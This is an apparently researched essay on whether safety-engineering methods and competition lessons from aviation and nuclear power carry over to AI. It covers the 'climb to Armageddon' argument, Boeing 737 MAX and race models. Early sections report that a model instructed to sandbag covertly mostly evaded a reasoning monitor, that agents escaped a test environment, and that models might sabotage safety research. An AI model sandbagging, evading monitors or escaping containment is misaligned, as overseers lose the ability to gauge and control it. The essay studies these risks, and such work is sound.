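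A more worrying result concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The result shows that a company could lose its ability to tell whether a model had become too capable for its safeguards, a hazard that Carlucci and colleagues labelled H-4. It doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, because OpenAI had instructed it to fail.

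OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's reported design did not cause the model's greater control over its own reasoning. But several experts told Fortune that the design, whatever its effect on Astra, could set a precedent for other companies and make future models harder to monitor.

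### Rough methods, improved quickly

One could accept all these weaknesses and still prefer poor safeguards now to good ones that come too late. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed that companies develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and revising it. Its main example was the if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks, which tie protections to capability thresholds.

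Karnofsky granted that AI looks nothing like a mature industry. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk partly because they focus on a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core. AI could cause many kinds of harm, and for some of them nobody can collect good evidence until dangerous systems exist. He thought mature methods could easily take decades to develop. Barak's figures for aviation support that estimate. Deaths per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold in 50 years, halving roughly every seven and a half years, which is far too slow to offset a hazard rate that doubles every four months.

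Since then, at least one commitment has taken effect. OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, a level that requires safeguards even for internal use. It encrypted the model's files, extended monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools, and paused work that did not comply. It also replaced two of its three tests for advanced biological design with three new ones. Karnofsky had asked critics to judge companies by how often they revised their methods, and OpenAI did fairly well on that measure.

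On other measures the record is weaker. OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and testing after an attack that harmed another company, Hugging Face, had exposed the gaps. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that each company still sets its own danger thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds when it likes. Frequent revisions therefore don't necessarily improve the rules.

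Karnofsky's approach also needs failures that people can survive and learn from, so it suits the period before an AI system could do irreversible harm. Byrnes's objection to gradual testing applies to this approach too when it is used on the first system that could do such harm.

### What carries over to AGI

Poorly suited methods can themselves cause harm. A contributor to *High reliability orgs and AI companies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, expected that a company importing expensive practices from aviation or medicine would drift into "normalization of deviance", where staff get used to breaking rules that seem pointless. Checklists work in those fields because people understand the work well enough to know what to include.

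Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider whether AI safety should count as a branch of safety engineering. They accept that much of it already fits, including work on distribution shift and on finding how a training goal can go wrong. But they reject the definition because it would exclude many proposals for regulation and philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. Their argument is about how to define the field, so it doesn't show that safety engineering methods fail when applied to AI, but it does give funders and companies a reason not to spend everything on those methods.

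Sorted by how much understanding each one requires, the methods fare as follows:

| Method | Present systems | AGI working with little supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Useful where an agent's job and permissions have clear limits | Useful for access, staffing and shutdown, but unable to list the dangers of work nobody has imagined |
| Containment and power switches | Worth having, though OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July | Helpful only while the system depends on hardware that people control, and they know when to act |
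| Monitoring of actions | Good at catching blatant sabotage, poor at catching deliberate underperformance | Dependent on AI monitors that people have reason to trust |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Still informative on hard tasks, less so than on earlier models | Unreliable unless developers reverse the present decline |
| Behavioural tests | Good for finding faults, weak for showing that none remain | Little evidence about a first chance to seize power |

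People can therefore use most of these methods with some confidence to postpone the first catastrophe from today's models. But none of the methods yet provides the understanding Byrnes asks for with AGI, which must be deep enough to predict behaviour in conditions that nobody can safely test.

Companies may also reach the right-hand column in some kinds of work long before they have AGI, and AI safety research is a likely early case. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage when Astra assisted with such research in a simulated company. But OpenAI acknowledges that people would struggle to tell from a model's actions alone whether it was deliberately underperforming at this research or lacked the ability. The plan to use extra time for automated alignment research depends on being able to tell the difference.

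## Could putting off the first failure make it worse?

If safeguards postpone a catastrophe without slowing AI development, the system that eventually causes it will be more powerful. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that, under certain assumptions, this makes safety measures worse than useless. They present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise to give up.

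### The doomed climber

Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall before she finishes her climb. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. If she falls later, she may die. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

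1. A safety failure is certain.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

A "failure" here is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the first premise is much stronger than the claim that something will go wrong. The second and third premises are about averages. The climber might land on pillows or on spikes, but a high fall is still worse on average than a low one.

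Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, locking front doors or using checklists in aircraft maintenance. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't help it become more dangerous over time. Checklists are a harder case, because they may have contributed to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people. But the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash, and Cappelen and colleagues say they would worry more if the industry were moving towards aircraft that carried millions. They leave nuclear safety as an open question, since one accident might trigger others. By the same reasoning, a checklist could be harmful in an AI company if it let the company keep building more dangerous systems.

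### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues think safety measures could make the next disaster worse by delaying it until AI is more powerful. Most people who favour these measures expect them to reduce the number of disasters, but that doesn't answer the objection, and an optimist must show that safety can improve faster than danger grows.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can reliably prevent disaster, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power. They also describe a "perfection barrier", meaning that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. If AI helped to build the safeguards, safety and danger might grow together, but the balance between them would fluctuate. Even if safety were usually ahead, one lapse would be enough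 for a disaster, and a later disaster would be worse because the danger would have grown.

Bottlenecks are a real problem, and adding safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. How close to perfect the safeguards must be depends on how long they have to last. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), which repeats these objections, considers human survival over a few thousand years. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 95 percent over 3,000 years but only 0.5 percent over five. Safeguards meant to cover only the transition period can therefore be useful even if they are far from perfect, although whatever replaces them has to be much better.

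Mitigation means accepting that a failure will happen and limiting the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug. They expect it to do little against the largest disasters, because undoing damage takes more precision than causing it, and nothing can bring back the dead. They add that mitigation may change when failures occur. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, so that a failure in year three does 9 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year one or year five, the average date stays the same but the average damage rises to 13.

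They make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and reduce the harm from those that still happen. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls, so her expected injuries could be smaller even though she climbs higher. Tight limits on an AI agent's permissions might work the same way, making an attack harder to start and containing one that succeeds.

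Holists reply that people should consider the whole future, not only the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but 2,000 fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI is similar. The later disasters may not be inevitable, and the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. AI that seems safe might also attract more funding, which would make the final disaster come sooner.

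Other holists accept the risk of catastrophe for the sake of AI's benefits. Cappelen and colleagues call this speculative, since the same power that could cure cancer could create a terrible virus. But they grant that the terrorist example raises a complicated question. This concession is important because if an early failure does nothing to prevent later ones, allowing it only adds to the harm.

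### How likely the later failure has to be

The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that without some safety measure, a failure that does 10 units of damage is certain. With the measure, a failure that does 100 units has probability *p*, and otherwise nothing goes wrong. The expected damage with the measure is 100*p*, so the measure makes things worse only if *p* exceeds 0.1. If failure is certain even with the measure, *p* is 1 and the expected damage is ten times greater. If *p* is 0.05, the measure halves the expected damage.

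Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that *AI Survival Stories* fails to substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that their objections show alignment is less likely to succeed, but don't prove that it will fail. Even without a wider conflict with humanity, AI could kill 10,000 people.

The argument can still hold if early failure isn't certain, however. If the early failure were only 20 percent likely, the break-even value of *p* would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. Either way, the measure has to reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage.

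Assuming only a tenfold difference in harm also makes the safety measure look better than it should. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the later one would kill all eight billion, the break-even probability is about one in 800,000. The deaths in the early failure then hardly affect the calculation, and the better choice depends almost entirely on which course makes the later failure less likely.

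The example so far assumes that the early failure rules out the later one. Suppose instead that the later failure still happens with probability *r*. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 10 + 100*r*, and the measure does harm only if *p* exceeds *r* + 0.1. For instance, if the company suffers the early failure, fixes the immediate fault and carries on, *r* might be 0.5. The measure would then be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of the later failure above 0.6. Cappelen and colleagues' argument therefore depends on early failures changing what people do next.

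### A limit on the damage, and time to prevent it

If damage can grow without limit, the break-even probability approaches zero as AI becomes more powerful. A ceiling on the damage would stop this, and human extinction is an obvious candidate. Cappelen and colleagues aren't sure that there is a ceiling, since an AI might enslave and torture people instead of killing them. They accept that if there is one, the argument applies only until a failure might reach it. If extinction is the ceiling, putting off the failure of a system that could already kill everyone can't make that failure worse.

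The argument therefore applies only while systems are below the ceiling, as today's are, but that is also when safety engineering works best.

Time can also lower the chance that the failure ever happens. Suppose a failure would be certain today and would cost 10, and that safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining chance each month. The cost of a failure grows as AI becomes more powerful, up to a ceiling of 100. With these invented figures, the expected cost depends on how long the failure is put off and how fast the damage grows:

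| Delay | Expected cost if damage doubles every 4 months | Expected cost if damage doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 43 | 8 |
| 2 years | 29 | 6 |
| 4 years | 9 | 3 |

When damage grows quickly, delaying the first failure by one or two years is worse than not delaying it. The damage reaches its ceiling after about 13 months, while the chance of failure keeps falling, so a delay becomes better than none after about 45 months. It would be hard to gain that much time through safeguards alone, since even a hundredfold cut in the hazard rate adds only about 27 months if the rate doubles every four months.

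At this rate of research, delay helps from the start if the damage from a failure takes longer than about 14 months to double. Slower capability development makes safeguards more valuable because research can then reduce the chance of failure faster than the damage grows.

### Small failures as warnings

Early failures might alarm people into changing course. *AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. A few years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research in time.

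Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near-accident to push for a ban on dangerous research. They expect an accident to be more persuasive if it is large, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fault that developers could easily fix. But accidents don't always lead to bans. Cars are still legal, and still getting bigger, even though they kill more than a million people a year.

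*AI Survival Stories* concedes that a tiny accident is unlikely to persuade humanity to stop. This fits poorly with the story of the climber, who is supposed to fall while still close to the ground. An early failure mild enough to be preferable to a later one may be too mild to work as a warning. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody and led OpenAI to tighten its controls, but did not lead to a ban.

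Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider the opposite possibility, that safety measures help because a worse first failure teaches people more. A climber may learn much more from a broken ankle than from a harmless tumble. They answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. This answer doesn't cover a first disaster so shocking that people stop climbing altogether. They call the hope for such an outcome somewhat naive but admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

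Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that accident leveraging would work. People who profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and a nearly fatal one might come too late. There might also be no warning if a misaligned system behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. They add that preventing minor accidents can teach people how to prevent catastrophic ones, and they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary.

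Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want more resources devoted to turning an accident into effective policy, which is sensible and doesn't require removing any safeguard. But *AI Survival Stories* also suggests that people who favour leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because liability prevents fewer accidents. That reasoning would count against requiring safety cases, and following it would give up a fairly dependable way to hold back dangerous systems for the chance that an accident of the right size leads to a ban.

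Safeguards don't have to hide warnings either. The technology that saved the imaginary city presumably left evidence that an AI had tried to destroy the city, and *AI Survival Stories* itself acknowledges that a near-accident might be enough to prompt a ban. If the company had to report the attempt, the public could learn of the danger without the city being destroyed. The worry is more serious for training that stops a model from misbehaving visibly but leaves the cause in place, because there may be nothing to report.

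### Which safety measures are like chalk?

The argument counts against measures that prevent early failures without slowing the growth of AI's power. Sterri and Skjelbred mention training on human feedback, which has arguably been crucial in making AI systems reliable enough to sell. Monitoring can have a similar effect if it lets a company keep using agents it would otherwise have withdrawn. *AI Survival Stories* adds that safe systems provide no natural stopping point, since researchers will keep making them more powerful as long as they seem safe.

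One commenter on LessWrong accepted that his own alignment methods were open to this criticism, but pointed out that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. If so, safety work may do little to speed them up, but it could still postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

Another reader objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, which some advocates consider the central safety measure. This objection is strong because a pause may put off the first failure for years without making the system that fails more powerful. The same applies to a safety case that keeps a company from starting its next training run, provided the company doesn't catch up later.

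The argument also doesn't apply to containment that works like the handles, or to research that lowers the chance of failure faster than the damage grows. It mostly doesn't apply to near-miss reporting either, because that warns people without requiring an accident.

Whether monitoring makes the first failure worse depends on what the company does with the results. The delay lowers the chance of a later disaster if researchers study the attempts that the monitor catches and the company holds back its next model until they understand them. But if the company takes a few months without a failure as permission to release a stronger model, the delay can make the first failure worse.

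## Did safety engineering survive competition in other industries?

Companies in older industries have also treated periods without accidents as permission to take more risk. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives the best-known explanation, drawing on decades of research into industrial accidents. It describes an organisation that can operate freely within three limits. If it spends too much, it goes bankrupt. If it asks too much of its staff, they can't do the work. If it cuts too many corners, it has an accident.

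People feel the first two limits every day. Managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both push the organisation towards the third limit. This can happen without anyone deciding to take more risk, because staff try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort.

The third limit is hard to see, especially where engineers have used defence in depth, because, as Rasmussen points out, breaking one of several safeguards usually has no visible effect. Suppose staff stop using one of the three independent safeguards in the earlier example, which each fail 10 percent of the time and face a dangerous test once a month. The monthly chance of an accident rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they still have an 89 percent chance of getting through the next year without one. They see the saving immediately, though the accident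 it makes more likely probably won't happen for years.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Truck companies had been sending overweight loads, the ferry company had been carrying too many passengers, and its managers had been pressing crews to save time. Each was keeping costs down in their own part of the business, and none could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used up. Rasmussen argued that removing the immediate cause in such a situation would probably just leave another cause to set off the accident later.

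Rasmussen started from accidents and worked backwards, so his cases show how drift happens but not how often. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns his account into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift. That makes his explanation more credible, but the simulation is built on his assumptions, so it can't show how common drift is in real companies.

### Drift without a rival

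Rasmussen blamed competition, but one of his own examples is Chernobyl, which the Soviet state ran without a commercial rival. NASA had no close rival for the space shuttle either when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had found seals damaged by hot gas after earlier flights, which was never supposed to happen. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they and their managers became more willing to accept the risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

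In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". She thought people at NASA had gradually changed their idea of what was normal, without knowingly breaking the rules, until the launch looked consistent with earlier decisions.

The shuttle's record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The programme had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. Those 24 flights justified 95 percent confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12 percent per flight.

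NASA's launch schedule put pressure on its staff even without a competitor. An AI developer with no rivals could therefore let its safety standards slip too, if it had promised its next model by a certain date. Competition adds to this pressure and makes it harder for one company to reduce it alone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a new version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing risked losing some of its largest customers, and the following year it decided to fit larger engines to the 737, which was first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane.

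The fullest official account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records.

In some conditions the larger engines tended to push the plane's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing assumed that if the sensor failed, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

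Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, because that training costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required the training. Drawing attention to MCAS would have made that requirement more likely, and Boeing got permission to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, could have stopped this. But according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the agency let employees of Boeing, which needed the plane approved, carry out some certification tasks on its behalf.

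Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Regulators in China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, and American airlines could not carry passengers on it again for about 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). The company eventually recommended the simulator training it had tried to avoid. Good Morning America reports that authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to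 review the new training before the plane returned to service.

Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the original certification of the 737 MAX followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took two crashes of a compliant plane in under five months as proof that the rules were at fault.

Competition shaped the decisions that led to the crashes, but it can't be the whole explanation. Airbus was competing with Boeing in the same market and put new engines on its own plane without a comparable disaster. It also matters that several countries' regulators could ground the MAX, because the FAA had grown too close to Boeing and the Chinese and European regulators had not.

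### Airlines competed and got safer

The long improvement in aviation safety continued despite the MAX crashes. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, the rate of fatal accidents fell by more than a third, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Results vary a lot from year to year. In 2025, accidents killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average, but two of the year's eight fatal accidents accounted for more than three quarters of those deaths.

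Until 1978 the American government controlled airline fares and routes. When it stopped, competition suddenly increased, and many people feared that airlines would save money on maintenance and training. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, the economist Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. After allowing for differences such as flight length, she found that the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year and did not rise after deregulation.

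She mainly asked whether financial pressure makes an airline more dangerous. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's figure reduced the chance that an accident had caused a low margin. She used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts of rare events.

In Rose's data, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. For an average airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic estimate falls just short of statistical significance. But the link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average over time, which makes it hard to argue that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

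The effect seemed to come mostly from smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Accidents were too rare to prove that size mattered, so she also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident and were about 29 times as common. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when their profits rose, though careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong.

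So financial pressure probably did erode safety, but not by much compared with the industry's long-term improvement. A typical difference in profit affected safety about as much as one year of that improvement. Rose thought closer FAA supervision might be one reason the largest airlines stayed safe when money was short.

A later study by Peter Madsen complicates the link with profit. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to his university, BYU, found that airlines were safest when doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its financial target. His explanation is that managers who can just about reach a target may trim safety spending to get there, probably without thinking of it that way. If he is right, a company close to a promised release date may need more supervision than one that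 has already missed it.

### Nuclear plants that had to compete

American nuclear plants went through a similar test around 2000. Until then, their owners sold electricity at regulated prices and could generally pass their costs on to customers. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of the reactors went to companies that sold power at market prices. The rest stayed under the old system, so researchers could compare the two groups.

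*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at the reactors that changed hands with how it changed over the same years at those that did not. This difference-in-differences estimate removes the effect of anything that improved safety equally in both groups, such as a new national rule.

She found that safety improved at the reactors that had to compete. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the kind of unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. They did this while generating considerably more electricity. All the estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

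Hausman thinks the reason is that shutdowns became much more expensive for owners. A nuclear plant costs little to run once it is built, so at market prices each day offline meant losing a large profit. Owners who wanted to avoid long shutdowns had to maintain their plants well.

The finding has not held up completely. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such research. They looked only at emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Even on the less favourable reading, there is no evidence that competition made the plants more dangerous, as people had feared it would.

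Nobody can measure the chance of a meltdown directly, so all of this evidence concerns smaller events that presumably become more likely as that chance rises. Hausman also stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without one, a safety problem need not lead to a shutdown, and the owner loses the reason to prevent such problems. She adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

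### Operators who inspected one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

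Companies do not usually pay for an organisation that criticises them in front of their peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the nuclear companies' reason for funding INPO in the title of his 1994 book about it, *Hostages of Each Other*. Voters and politicians would judge every plant by an accident at the worst one. The risk researcher Vicki Bier said in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* that one serious accident anywhere would be disastrous for the whole industry.

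The law also made operators share the cost of accidents. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the financial cover required by the Price-Anderson Act at about $660 million per accident in 1987. Most of that money would have come from charging the owners of all reactors after an accident at any one of them. This gave careful operators a direct financial interest in how careless ones behaved. But the law also capped what operators could owe, so they did not bear the full cost of a very large accident.

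INPO's influence had limits. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO followed with a scathing review, and the plant owner's top executives left in 1988. INPO's persuasion worked much better once the government had shown it would close a plant. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's later improvement came from INPO.

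Another reason the arrangement was easier for nuclear operators than it would be for AI companies is that most operators in 1979 were local monopolies. A company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. An AI company that lets a rival's engineers inspect its training methods could lose its lead.

### What frontier AI has

Competition did much less damage to safety in these industries than one would expect from Rasmussen's account alone. They shared several conditions that AI has only in part:

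| Condition | Aviation and nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An outside regulator that can stop operations | The FAA can ground planes and the NRC can close plants | Developers mostly decide for themselves when to stop |
| Liability for accidents | Airlines and manufacturers pay victims, and reactor owners share the cost of any accident | Victims can sue, but developers share no common fund |
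| Shared accident data | Governments investigate crashes and publish many of the results | Some reporting duties and voluntary accounts, with no common investigator |
| Slow product cycles | Boeing made 13 models of the 737 in 50 years | Developers release new models every few months |
| Failures that people can survive and study | 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, most of them without deaths | True of today's systems, but perhaps not of AGI |

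Even aviation does not share data perfectly. IATA found that, for investigations from 2019 to 2023, governments completed only 63 percent of accident reports as international rules require. AI developers would not need a perfect system to learn from each other as airlines do.

AI companies have some of the commercial incentive that Hausman describes. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files will probably lose the customer, so competition gives it a reason to fix that fault. The incentive is much weaker for dangers that customers can't see. If a model quietly sabotages safety research inside the company that built it, customers won't complain and the company won't lose revenue. Competition could therefore make AI products more dependable without reducing the worst risks. A regulator could change this by halting training after a serious incident, as the NRC halts a reactor, so that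 the company would lose money even over faults that never reached a customer.

The difference in speed is harder to fix. According to Rasmussen, American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules for a hazard. A company that releases a model every four months would release 18 to 30 in that time. One way round this, he writes, is a "general duty" on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure people. The law sets the aim and companies work out how to meet it, so legislators don't have to rewrite it for every new machine. A duty to make a safety case works similarly. Both still need inspectors who understand the latest systems well enough to tell when a company is wrong.

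Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to find the limit of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. He had less faith in wider margins, which people tend to use up, or in safety campaigns, which work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. Pilots have stall warnings, but AI developers have no comparable instrument because they can't yet measure how close a model is to escaping their control. A model that recognises tests may also make the limit look further away than it is.

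The successes also took a long time and many failures. Airlines became safe partly because investigators could study thousands of accidents, none of which destroyed the industry or killed more than a small fraction of its passengers. AI developers can study events like the attack on Hugging Face in the same way, but they could not study a successful AI takeover.

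## How far would a race between AI developers undo the gains?

AI companies compete under few of the outside limits that airlines and nuclear plants had. No race to AGI has finished, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and one experiment in which people raced for money.

Competition can cancel a safety gain in three ways. Suppose a company has monitors and access controls that halve its hazard rate. It might drop some of them because they slow its engineers down. It might keep them all but use the lower risk to justify training its next model sooner. Or it might hold the next model back until the safeguards are ready for it, and lose its lead to a less careful rival. An audit of safeguards would reveal that a company had dropped its monitors, but not that it had kept them and sped up, and it wouldn't help a company that fell behind.

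### Cutting the safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

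A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for "enmity". Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all *n* teams choose a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Safety therefore falls with more rivals or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

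Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that teams can differ in capability by up to twice what a team gains from dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

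This race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can take only as much care over safety as its lead over the second team allows, which is almost none in a close race. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell that the race is close. Adding teams also usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field is then more likely to produce a very capable winner with little reason to neglect safety.

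Safety engineering can reduce how much precautions slow a team down, and halving that slowdown has the same effect as doubling μ. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. Reducing the slowdown therefore helps even in a fierce race, though the teams still choose far less safety than they could.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, supports this emphasis on how much safety reduces performance. In their model, evenly matched developers maintain high levels of safety if doing so barely reduces performance. If safety reduces performance a lot, helping the weaker developer catch up makes both compromise on safety.

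Making winning matter less can also reduce the pressure. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the Armstrong model a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the teams valued those causes as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize would halve the effective enmity. For the five teams in the bottom row, with all capabilities public, that would lower the risk from 67 to 45 percent.

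Ordinary markets may also reward safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI company's model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the company can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally increases investment in safety. But these customers will pay only to avoid harms that cost them money, and the effect of competition among them is weak evidence about how rival developers would behave in a race towards AGI.

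### When danger keeps developers careful

Some races are so dangerous that developers don't benefit from cutting corners. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything.

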